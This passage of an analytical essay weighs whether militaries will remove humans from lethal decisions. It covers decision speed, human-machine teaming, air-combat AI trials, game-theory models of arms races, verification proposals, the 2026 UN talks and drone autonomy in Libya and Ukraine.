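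Commanders could give people more time to veto an attack. Against parked vehicles, waiting 30 seconds would usually do little harm, and a few people could supervise a large swarm reasonably well. Against a launcher that is about to fire, commanders could lose the target or the people it is aiming at during the same wait. Workload alone is therefore a reason to replace approval with a veto, but not to make the veto window too short to use. To justify a window that short, commanders must also believe that saving those seconds matters more than catching the mistakes a person would have caught.

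## Whether faster decisions win battles

Shortening the time for a veto makes sense only if the seconds saved help a military win, which is the third premise. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece, argues that software can help a person decide sooner, but the decision cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. On this view, an opponent who removes the person can act first, and can keep doing so.

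Suppose one army spots an enemy gun at a crossroads. If the army takes ten minutes to order a strike, the shells may land after the gun has moved. If it takes one minute, it probably hits the gun, and the enemy commander's next order, which relied on that gun, no longer makes sense. He issues a new one, but by then he has lost something else. Military writers call this getting inside the opponent's decision cycle. It works only if the quick decisions are mostly right, because an army gains nothing by quickly shelling the wrong crossroads.

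### Boyd and orientation

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that the popular reading of Boyd leaves out the most important part, which is how orientation shapes every other step in the fuller version he presented in 1995. Orientation is the picture of the world that people bring to a situation, formed by their culture, their experience and what has just happened to them. It affects what they notice, which options they consider and how they act, and the results then change it. The crew of the Vincennes believed they were under attack and misread accurate data, so faster data would not have helped them.

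Johnson thinks that AI does well at narrow tasks in stable settings, such as logistics, but that war keeps producing situations with no close precedent. Data are scarce or deliberately false, and the enemy tries to change the rules. A system trained on past cases may not recognise when those cases no longer apply. Automation therefore speeds up every part of the loop except judgement, which is needed to make speed useful. He also doubts that militaries can avoid the problem by limiting AI to minor tactical decisions, because those can have strategic effects.

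Other military writers divide the work differently. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* predicts that machines will speed up observing, orienting and acting, and leaves deciding to a person. If Johnson is right about orientation, it is the wrong step to automate, because a commander who decides from a picture that software has assembled cannot easily tell what the software left out.

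Scholars also disagree about how useful the loop is. Johnson reports that some critics find it vague, hard to test and of little use beyond air combat, while defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy. But the third premise, that speed wins battles, could be true even if the officers who hold it have misread Boyd.

Johnson's objection is weakest where designers can do the orienting in advance, as they largely can for a gun that shoots at missiles over open water. The objection, which he made in 2022, is also limited to narrow AI. He accepts that a machine with general human-level intelligence could complete the whole loop without people.

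A simple model shows when speed outweighs judgement. Suppose a situation changes at random moments, on average once every *T* seconds. The chance that it has not changed after a delay of *d* seconds is e^(−d/T). Suppose also that a person takes 60 seconds and judges correctly 95% of the time, while a machine takes one second and judges correctly 80% of the time. These figures are invented. Multiplying the two chances gives the share of decisions that are both correct and still up to date:

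| Average time between changes | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 13% | 77% |
| 2 minutes | 58% | 79% |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 80% |

On these assumptions, the machine does better than the person only when the situation changes more often than about once every six minutes. The model treats all errors as equally serious, which favours the machine if a wrong decision kills friendly troops and a late one only misses a target. But if the machine also has better judgement, waiting for a person makes things worse however often the situation changes. The strength of Johnson's case therefore depends on how long people remain better at orientation.

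### A failed forecast from the 1960s

Military planners have expected technology to displace human skill before. According to *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015), American planners in the 1960s thought radar and guided missiles would end close combat between aircraft. The armed forces largely stopped teaching dogfighting and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun. The Air Force and the Navy had expected a major advantage, but in the first half of the air war over Vietnam they lost one aircraft for every two they shot down.

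The Air Force blamed its technology and improved its missiles and aircraft. The Navy blamed its training and set up TOPGUN, a school where pilots practised realistic air combat. From 1970 to 1973 the Navy shot down more than 12 aircraft for each one it lost, while the Air Force's ratio did not improve.

This is good evidence that skill still mattered in an age of missiles, though the services did not run it as an experiment and may have differed in more than training. It is weaker evidence about the long run. The planners' forecast was wrong about the 1960s, perhaps because the technology was immature, but it proved more accurate later. In the 1991 Gulf War, American fighters made nearly all their air-to-air kills with missiles.

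Some of Herr's own evidence is also dated. He wrote that image recognition could not reliably pick out a stoplight from a moving car, and he expected that in 2030 human brains would still be substantially better than computers at the highest-level cognitive tasks. His point about hacking has held up better. If an enemy can feed false signals to an autonomous force, that force may become a liability, and a person on the spot has some chance of noticing that something is wrong. Faster decisions don't help with this and may let the damage spread further before anyone notices.

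### Centaurs and minotaurs

Herr also pointed out that people and machines can work together, so the choice isn't only between one and the other. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, popularised this idea among military planners as "centaur warfighting", after the creature of Greek myth with a human head and torso on a horse's body. In Scharre's version, machines supply speed and precision, while people supply judgement in unfamiliar situations.

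The model of human-machine teaming came from chess, as Scharre (2015) explained in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which people played with the help of chess programs. Two amateurs with three personal computers won one such tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. For a while, the best chess players in the world were teams of humans and computers.

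Scharre's military example was C-RAM, whose operator authorises each target to lower the risk of hitting friendly forces. He accepted that as fighting speeds up, more systems might need a person who only supervises. In a 2018 briefing, he gave only speed and the loss of communications as reasons to take the human out of the loop altogether.

The chess model has since failed in two ways. First, according to the Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*, the human adds nothing when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for each move. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Second, the human lacks the skill to help, even with more time. In a podcast debate, the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), Scharre conceded that chess programs had become so strong that the human partner "just gets in the way". Kasparov now compares the human to a shepherd, who picks the right program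 for a task and leaves it to work.

Chess favours the machine, though, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times. Scharre said in the same debate that real opponents have many more ways to be clever and nefarious. The concession about chess shows that a mixed team can lose its advantage, but not when that will happen in war.

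Scharre's opponent in the debate was the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) predict that machines will be in charge of many human-machine teams. They call such a team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body. Their main reason is that AI has improved faster at cognitive tasks than robots have at physical ones. A computer can rank targets for an artillery battery, but people still have to tow and load the guns. In Amazon's warehouses, software already directs workers to the items they must fetch.

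Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaurs (teams in which machines direct humans) to beat centaurs (teams in which humans direct machines), because they think letting a computer allocate targets is the best way to decide and act faster than the enemy. If the computer's advice is usually right and draws on sensor data that soldiers cannot see, ignoring it endangers everyone nearby. The advice eventually comes to have the force of an order, even if nobody has told soldiers to obey it.

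They offer no combat results to support this, and a warehouse is weak evidence about combat, since its owner designed it around the software and nobody is trying to destroy it. They also admit that the contrast is overdrawn, because a squad that takes orders from a machine may still belong to an army that a human general commands. But they point out that a military can keep thousands of soldiers at the front and still take people out of the decision to attack, a possibility that forecasts of robot armies miss.

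Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue that a person can make a fast system worse because handing decisions back and forth causes delays. When thousands of sensors and drones depend on one another, they argue, even a short human delay makes the next decision out of date, and the delays accumulate. They say advocates of human-machine teams ignore this when they assume that people and machines must perform better together than either would alone because they have different strengths.

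They expect people under this pressure to improvise. An officer might approve recommendations in bundles without examining each one, accept whatever the machine proposes, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach him. The military would still say he was in the loop. One Israeli officer who used Lavender, an AI system that selected bombing targets in Gaza, recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but "a stamp of approval".

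The account of how oversight decays is convincing, but it doesn't show that fighting must happen at that speed. Lavender's users had a long list of targets and could have taken longer to work through it. Their commanders could have assigned more staff or bombed fewer targets. Hill and Gerras conclude that lethal machines acting without human intervention are probably inevitable, but this conclusion also depends on the machines deciding well enough alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that current AI is most fragile in the conditions that make autonomy most useful, such as high speed and lost communications.

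### AI in air combat

Air combat offers the most direct test of human pilots against AI. In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight companies and universities had written programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. The winning program, from a small contractor called Heron Systems, then fought a human pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He flew in a virtual-reality simulator, and both sides could use only guns.

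Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the program won all five fights and that Banger never hit it, though he survived longer in each round. Five fights are a small sample, and a program that won only 55% of the time would win five in a row about once in 20 attempts. Banger's lack of hits suggests a larger gap than that, but he was only one pilot.

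It is harder to say how much of the gap came from speed. The program had at least three other advantages:

- It received perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reported that the organisers could only partly reproduce this for Banger.
- It ignored the Air Force's training rules, such as the ban on passing within 500 feet of another aircraft. Banger had built his habits around those rules and began by following them.
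- It aimed extremely well. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called its targeting "superhuman", according to Aviation Today (2020).

The magazine also reported that the program could adjust its flying at the "nanosecond level", but an aircraft cannot change course that quickly. A fighter turning at nine times the force of gravity strays from its previous path by ½ × 88 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds. After one second it is about 44 m away, enough to put an aircraft 15 m long well clear of a burst aimed at its old path. After a quarter of a second it is less than 3 m away. A program that reacts in a quarter of a second therefore has a large advantage over a pilot who needs a full second, but reacting in a nanosecond would add very little.

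The simulation left out most of what surrounds a dogfight. The pilots did not have to find the enemy, work out whether an aircraft was hostile or decide whether to fight at all. There were no missiles, jamming or wingmen. The Next Web (2020) raised the possibility that the program had exploited a quirk of the simulator. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, said that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet.

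Test flights have since resolved some of these doubts. DARPA announced in April 2024 that AI programs had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The last of these included dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not need to take over during the dogfights. The flights show that AI can perform such manoeuvres in a real jet with imperfect sensors, but DARPA did not publish the results, so we can't tell from them whether AI wins dogfights.

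In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing reported that an AI program had flown a Gripen E fighter in practice long-range combat, including against another real Gripen. Aircraft fight with missiles at that range, so the trial was more like modern air combat than a practice gunfight would be. The program manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A machine can therefore handle the fastest part of the fight while a person still approves the shot, at least when the missile's flight is long enough that a second's delay matters little.

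That arrangement depends on the pilot trusting the program. War on the Rocks reported that one pilot in DARPA's research on such teams distrusted the AI so much that he switched it off before it could do anything. Patriot crews made the opposite mistake by trusting their system too much.

### Engagements and campaigns

A dogfight lasts minutes, but a campaign can last months and depends on ammunition, repairs, intelligence and political decisions. Boyd himself expected the higher levels of a military to work more slowly than the lower ones. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he argued that the lower levels must fit their faster rhythm to the slower one above them, or the force will lose cohesion.

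Suppose it takes 24 hours to find a supply depot, plan an attack and move the weapons into range, including ten minutes for a commander's approval. Removing the approval would shorten the operation by less than 1%. Automating the planning could save hours while keeping the commander's approval. The Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* describes higher headquarters as already passing some of their knowledge work to generative AI. At this level, a military that wants to move faster has better options than taking people out of the decision to attack.

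Winning engagements doesn't guarantee winning the war either. The US Navy's pilots reached their ratio of 12 to one between 1970 and 1973, and South Vietnam still fell in 1975. But a few hours of fighting sometimes settle a campaign. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and Egypt's army fought the rest of the Six-Day War with little protection from the air. Israel's pilots rearmed and returned to attack very quickly, but they were carrying out a plan that people had spent years preparing, against airfields whose positions they already knew.

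## Why rivalry was expected to defeat restraint

The fourth premise is that rivals who cannot trust each other's restraint will delegate decisions to machines, even if they doubt that this wins wars, because each fears the other will do so first. Robert Work, then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave the best-known version of this argument at a Washington Post forum on 30 March 2016. "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision," he said, except for things that happen faster than a person can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer 2016) also quotes Work's admission that the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" what it would do.

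At the time, Work was promoting the Third Offset, a strategy for using new technology to make up for the growing strength of China and Russia. The first offset, in the 1950s, relied on nuclear weapons to balance larger Soviet forces, and the second, from the 1970s, relied on precision weapons and stealth. Work told a London audience that conventional deterrence had weakened and needed strengthening (Cronk, 2015, *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting*).

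MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy* lists the strategy's five parts as Work described them in December 2015: machines that learn, machines that help people decide, equipment that helps people perform better, teams of people and unmanned systems, and semi-autonomous weapons that can withstand electronic warfare. These weapons would still attack only targets that an operator had selected. Work had also stressed human-machine teaming in a speech that November. Freedberg (2015), in *Centaur Army*, explained this teaming as a way to use the one American advantage that China could not copy or steal, its people.

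Work was therefore not announcing a plan to take humans out of the loop. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2016 and 2017 that he expected the delegation of lethal authority to happen "inexorably", which goes further than his remarks at the forum, where he called the spread of unmanned vehicles inexorable and said that the United States would not give machines lethal authority. But his promise depended on what rivals did. A Chinese or Russian planner who heard it would also have noticed that the Pentagon was investing heavily in autonomy and might change its policy at any time. The planner therefore had a reason to prepare, and those preparations would give the Pentagon the evidence it was watching for.

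### The arms-race argument

In July 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter arguing that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable. The weapons would need no rare or costly raw materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them. The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter was published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that works on risks from technology.

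Altmann and Sauer developed the argument in 2017, borrowing the idea of arms-race instability from a 1985 study of missile defence by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In arms-race instability, one side's deployment provokes the other's, which leads the first to deploy still more. They thought the danger was greatest when a new technology seems to promise a clear advantage, because each side watches the other, guesses at what it cannot see and hurries so as not to fall behind.

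Altmann and Sauer asked in *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on "killer robots"* (2016) who would allow a "killer robot gap". The phrase recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, although the United States was in fact ahead. A military that cannot see what its rival has may therefore race even when the rival is not racing.

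The pair also argued that autonomous weapons would be unusually easy to acquire. A nuclear programme needs ores and centrifuges, but autonomy is mostly software, which others can copy or steal by hacking. The price of lidar, a laser sensor used in self-driving cars, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The number of countries with armed drones had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and in their view any country developing armed drones could make some of them autonomous. A crude version that fired whenever a simple program recognised a pattern was already feasible.

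This is good evidence that states could follow a rival quickly, but weaker evidence that they would want to. Most of those countries had armed drones for years while people still fired the weapons. The forecast also requires an argument about incentives, which a simple model can provide.

### A model of the choice

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to keep humans in the loop or delegate. The numbers below are invented and show only how each side ranks the outcomes, with its own payoff first.

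| | Rival keeps humans in the loop | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep humans in the loop** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Delegate** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps humans in the loop, a state that delegates gets 4 instead of 3. If the rival delegates, a state that also delegates gets 2 instead of 1. Each state therefore does better by delegating, whatever the other does. Both delegate and get 2 each, though they could have had 3 each by keeping humans in the loop.

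Governments that want responsible limits on military AI fear that a less conscientious enemy would exploit any limits they accept. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called their position a prisoner's dilemma, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*.

In this game, knowing the rival's intentions does not help. Let *p* be the chance that the rival keeps humans in the loop. The average payoffs are then:

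keep humans in the loop: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

delegate: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

Delegating is better by exactly 1 at every value of *p*, so even a military certain of its rival's restraint would delegate, to gain an advantage rather than out of fear.

### The military's own reasons to hold back

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, gave the main counter-argument in *When Speed Kills* (2019). He argued that militaries value control and reliability, so a weapon that may hit their own troops or start a fight commanders did not order is worth less to them, however fast it is. Armed forces therefore have their own reasons to hold back a weapon they do not trust. Altmann and Sauer had accepted part of this point, noting that autonomous weapons could kill friendly forces too quickly for anyone to intervene, which gives militaries an incentive to keep people in the decision.

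The effect on the model can be large. Suppose accidents cut the payoff for delegating alone from 4 to 2.5 and leave the other payoffs unchanged. The average payoff for keeping humans in the loop is still 1 + 2*p*, but the average for delegating is now:

2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Restraint is at least as good when

1 + 2*p* ≥ 2 + 0.5*p*

1.5*p* ≥ 1

*p* ≥ 2/3.

A military should now hold back if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual delegation, because neither side gains by departing from either one alone. The worse the accidents are, the less confidence a military needs in its rival's restraint. If accidents cut the lone delegator's payoff to 2, a chance of one half is enough, but if they cut it only to 3, a military would have to be certain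 that its rival will hold back.

The model assumes that accidents matter less when both sides delegate, which is debatable. It could be true because speed is worth more against an enemy who is also fast. But suppose accidents reduce a side's payoff by 1.5 whenever it delegates, whatever its rival does. Restraint is then always the better choice, yielding 3 rather than 2.5 if the rival shows restraint and 1 rather than 0.5 if the rival delegates. In this version, which suits Horowitz's argument best, a military can keep humans in the loop without a treaty or trust in its rival.

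Horowitz's argument is stronger for the present than for the distant future. If testing makes the weapons more reliable, the risk of accidents falls and the game moves back towards a prisoner's dilemma. Militaries also have to recognise that a weapon is unreliable before they hold it back, which the US Army failed to do with Patriot before the shootdowns of 2003. Some forces may care less about reliability. Altmann and Sauer expected less scrupulous states and armed groups to accept crude weapons that a professional military would reject.

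### Which game fits the evidence

Work's remarks fit the assurance game best. In a prisoner's dilemma he would have wanted to delegate even if every competitor held back, but he said American policy might change in response to a competitor's behaviour. But his remarks are weak evidence, because a promise of restraint is easy to make while the technology is immature.

The Air Force's restriction on Patriot batteries after those shootdowns suggests that accidents can matter more to a military than speed. But Iraq had no comparable automated forces, so the decision shows how one behaves against a weak rival.

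Automatic missile defence fits neither game. A ship's crew automates its guns because it could not stop a fast missile by hand, whether or not a person on the other side approved the launch. Two navies may both be safer with such guns, in which case delegation leaves nobody worse off. The same reasoning explains Work's exception for things faster than human reaction. That exception rests on the first premise and does not require a less scrupulous competitor.

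A state that expects to win the race because its software is better might value mutual delegation at 3.5 and mutual restraint at 3. It would then prefer that both sides delegate, and assurances of its rival's restraint would not persuade it to hold back. The leading developers' opposition to a treaty could therefore reflect confidence as well as fear. Diplomats' public statements rarely show which, and a government may well feel both.

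### Why assurance is hard

In an assurance game, a military that thinks its rival probably won't delegate can hold off too. Arms control has often created this confidence by letting each side count the other's weapons. Satellites and inspectors can count missile silos and bombers, but neither can reveal whether a drone waits for human approval. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference may be a single checkbox on an operator's screen, and that an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely controlled one.

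Inspecting the software would not solve the problem either. No state would want foreigners to read the code that runs its weapons, since they might learn how to defeat those weapons. A state that did allow an inspection could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving. An honest state therefore has no simple way to prove its restraint, and a rival that plans for the worst will assume that the state is not restraining itself.

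Secrecy also weakens another protection. Rivals who face each other for years can deter cheating by threatening to respond in kind, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the rivalry lasts *T* years, though neither side knows this in advance. One side secretly delegates and goes undetected for *n* years, after which its rival delegates too, and both continue that way. With the original payoffs, the cheat collects 4 a year until discovery and 2 a year afterwards, compared with 3 a year for holding back. Cheating pays if

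4*n* + 2(*T* − *n*) > 3*T*

which simplifies to *n* > *T*/2. In a rivalry of ten years, cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than five. For a weapon that inspectors can count, that would be difficult. For a change of software that a military tests in private and saves for a war, it may be easy.

Mark Gubrud and Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013, which Altmann and Sauer took up in their 2017 article. A treaty would require human control over the selection and attack of targets, and each state would install recorders called "glass boxes" to show afterwards that it had complied. The scheme would work as follows:

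1. The weapon system keeps a record of the data that passed between it and its operators just before an attack, including the commands to select and engage the target.
2. The state keeps this record secret. The glass box stores only a time stamp and a "hash", a short code that a computer calculates from the record. Changing any part of the record would produce a different hash.
3. If another state suspects an illegal attack, it can ask for the record. The accused state hands it over in encrypted form to an international monitoring organisation.
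4. Investigators recalculate the hash. If it matches the one in the box, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

The box is called "glass" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software would be open to examination. It would avoid the need for continuous inspection and let a state answer a false accusation without publishing its secrets. Altmann and Sauer also suggest that blockchain, a kind of database that resists tampering, might improve it.

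But a matching hash proves only that a record has not changed, and the record could have been false from the start. A program could send the approval signal in place of an operator, and the box would store it. Even a genuine approval would not show that the operator had time to examine the target. A blockchain would solve neither problem, because it also protects only what has already been entered.

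The scheme also depends on someone noticing an attack and having grounds to suspect that no human approved it, but the wreckage of a drone looks the same either way. A state could also use weapons without recorders, or claim that the record was lost in the fighting. Most importantly, the recorders only provide evidence about past attacks. They can't show that a state will keep humans in the loop when the next war starts, which is what a rival most needs to know. If states agreed to install them, the recorders would mainly make cheating more politically damaging.

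### The UN talks to the end of 2026

States have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before they came into use, and campaigners hoped to repeat that success. Sauer warned in 2016 that autonomous weapons had much greater military value than blinding lasers, so the precedent might not apply. The convention also works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal.

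In 2016, according to Sauer, no government openly argued for deploying autonomous weapons, and only Israel and the United States suggested that they might have benefits. Opposition to a treaty was clearer by the December 2021 review conference. Most countries there wanted to open negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing them.

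In 2023 the members gave a group of government experts the more modest task of agreeing on the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. A United Nations (2026) transcript records that the experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian diplomats had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That safeguard was close to keeping a human in the loop, and the two governments removed it even though nobody had yet decided whether the text would bind them.

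Supporters of a treaty did much better outside the convention, where a majority can pass a resolution. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations won 163 votes. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Such a resolution cannot oblige anyone to negotiate, and many of the 163 countries in favour have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up.

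The convention's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to start negotiations on binding rules, and about 100 countries supported such rules. The United States had proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding agreement instead. The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise under which members will spend two years working out an agreement by consensus. The experts will then recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

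Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that campaigns on international law, described the result as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

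Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'*. Russia also delayed the conference with procedural objections that forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Diplomats told the Guardian, in a report relayed by RBC-Ukraine, that the Russians had not acted in good faith but the Americans had looked for a compromise. The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. It also describes European and NATO countries as open to a new protocol, so some of these governments may have been willing to accept binding rules without pushing for them.

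China abstained in October, but the Guardian's report counts it among the countries that in November supported a new protocol or were open to one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous and favours a binding agreement only "when conditions have matured". This ambiguity leaves China free to support a treaty in public while its rivals block one.

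The absence of a treaty fits the forecast that rivalry would defeat restraint, but it doesn't show that fear of a rival was the cause. Russia says existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. That may be a pretext, but a state that expected to benefit from autonomous weapons would block a treaty just as readily as one that feared a rival's. The absence of a treaty also doesn't mean that a military has taken people out of its decisions, because a government can refuse to bind itself and still keep humans in the loop for Horowitz's reasons.

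Some observers want supporters to write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty wouldn't need Russian or American consent, and it might make autonomous weapons less respectable. But it would do little to reassure a military whose main rival had not signed. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the mine ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia, which they all border.

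## How far militaries have delegated, and for what reasons

The wars of the 2020s show how far militaries have delegated better than their governments' diplomacy does. In August 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross told diplomats that militaries used autonomous weapons mostly against certain kinds of military object, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. Rešlová reproduces the statement in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for law students. The description fits missile defence. If it was still accurate in late 2026, the forecast that automatic fire would spread to other kinds of fighting had not yet come true.

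### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known possible exception had already been reported when the Red Cross spoke. In 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish support, drove commander Khalifa Haftar's troops away from Tripoli. The UN panel of experts wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 then hunted down the retreating convoys, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

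The panel did not say outright that a Kargu-2 had attacked without a link to its operator, or that one had killed anybody. It attributed the attacks to piloted aircraft "or" weapons such as the Kargu-2, so a piloted aircraft could have made any of them. The offensive also used heavy artillery and rocket launchers. An article in The Verge, which Rešlová reprints, applied the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces in general, but the panel used it for their Pantsir air-defence systems.

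Experts read the passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought it heavily implied that the drones had used machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could work autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) describes a drone that an operator can fly manually or leave to recognise and attack people by itself. The manufacturer, STM, denied that it could attack autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, but STM had advertised on-board algorithms that respond to targets including a "person".

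If the drones did operate autonomously, the need for fast reactions is unlikely to be the reason, because an operator has plenty of time to approve a strike on a retreating convoy. Jamming is a possible reason but an undocumented one. The jamming that the panel described came from the government's side and disabled Haftar's drones. An autonomous drone pursuing retreating fighters would also have had to judge whether a man was wounded or trying to surrender, and the Lieber Institute doubts that image recognition can do this reliably.

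Israel's Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, is decades older and a clearer case of an attack without a person in the loop. Crews often switch their radars off to avoid attracting missiles, so the drone can circle for up to nine hours until one comes back on. Its designers delegated the final choice because the drone has to wait for a target, not because the decision has to be made in seconds.

### Attack drones in Ukraine

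In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre said that the tens of thousands of drones at the front in Ukraine were mostly remotely controlled. They also did not cooperate with one another, so they were not swarms in the sense military planners had in mind. The forecasts had their best chance of coming true in Ukraine, since both sides have flown enormous numbers of drones through heavy jamming.

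The main change in small attack drones has been to automate the end of the flight. A pilot steers the drone by video from its camera, and the picture often breaks up near the target because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind trees or a hill. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones therefore carry a computer that can finish the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the computer follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

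Suppose a jammer on a truck cuts a drone's control link when the drone is 300 m away and flying at 25 m/s. The operator cannot steer it for the last 12 seconds, during which a truck moving at 10 m/s travels 120 m. The drone would probably miss without automatic guidance, which can steer it to the target the operator chose. But the operator can no longer call off the attack if a civilian car pulls alongside or the computer starts following the wrong vehicle.

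How much a military has to delegate to a drone depends on where the drone loses its link to the pilot. If the pilot can recognise a truck from 800 m and jamming starts 300 m from it, he can still choose the target. If jamming starts 5 km away, the drone flies the last three minutes or more without him, and he never sees the truck. Someone must then choose a fixed target before launch, or the drone must search for one itself.

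Some drones reportedly already do this. The Ukrainian developer of the Saker Scout said in 2023 that the drone had attacked on its own on a small scale, and Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that Russia's V2U could search for and select targets on its own. Neither claim is conclusive, because a developer has a product to sell, and an enemy who examines wreckage can learn what a drone carries but not which settings its crew used.

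Both armies also counter jamming without giving up human control by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, and radio jammers cannot affect it. It limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it does not suit every mission. Still, its wide use shows that jamming does not by itself force a military to hand control to machines.

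Participants in the American debate have generally treated these weapons as less than fully autonomous. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) called the weapons in use in Ukraine "partially autonomous" and vital to the defence of democracy. Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which was then refusing to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The term "partially autonomous" is accurate for weapons whose pilot marks the target.

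### Defences against drones

Drones have also created a new defensive task, which sometimes leaves more time for decisions than missile defence does. Russia's long-range attack drones, many of them versions of the Iranian Shahed, cruise at about 180 km/h. If defenders detect one 50 km away, they have nearly 17 minutes to decide whether to attack it.

Ukraine uses small interceptor drones against attack drones because the interceptors cost much less than missiles. A pilot typically flies the interceptor by video, guided by radar, but in some models a computer steers the final approach because people react too slowly. If the two aircraft meet head-on at a combined 450 km/h, they cover the last 100 m in 0.8 seconds, which leaves a pilot almost no time to correct his aim. The computer takes over only the steering, after a person has decided minutes earlier to bring the target down.

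The number of drones is the greater difficulty, because Russia has launched hundreds in a night and a pilot can chase only one at a time. Automating more of the flight would let fewer pilots handle more interceptors, without requiring a machine to decide which aircraft are hostile.

Guns and lasers at short range come closer to the first premise. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described to the technology news outlet Pirate Wires (2026) a case in which hundreds of drones descend at night on a base full of sleeping soldiers and an AI system shoots them down with a laser. He argued that no human could defend against such an attack.

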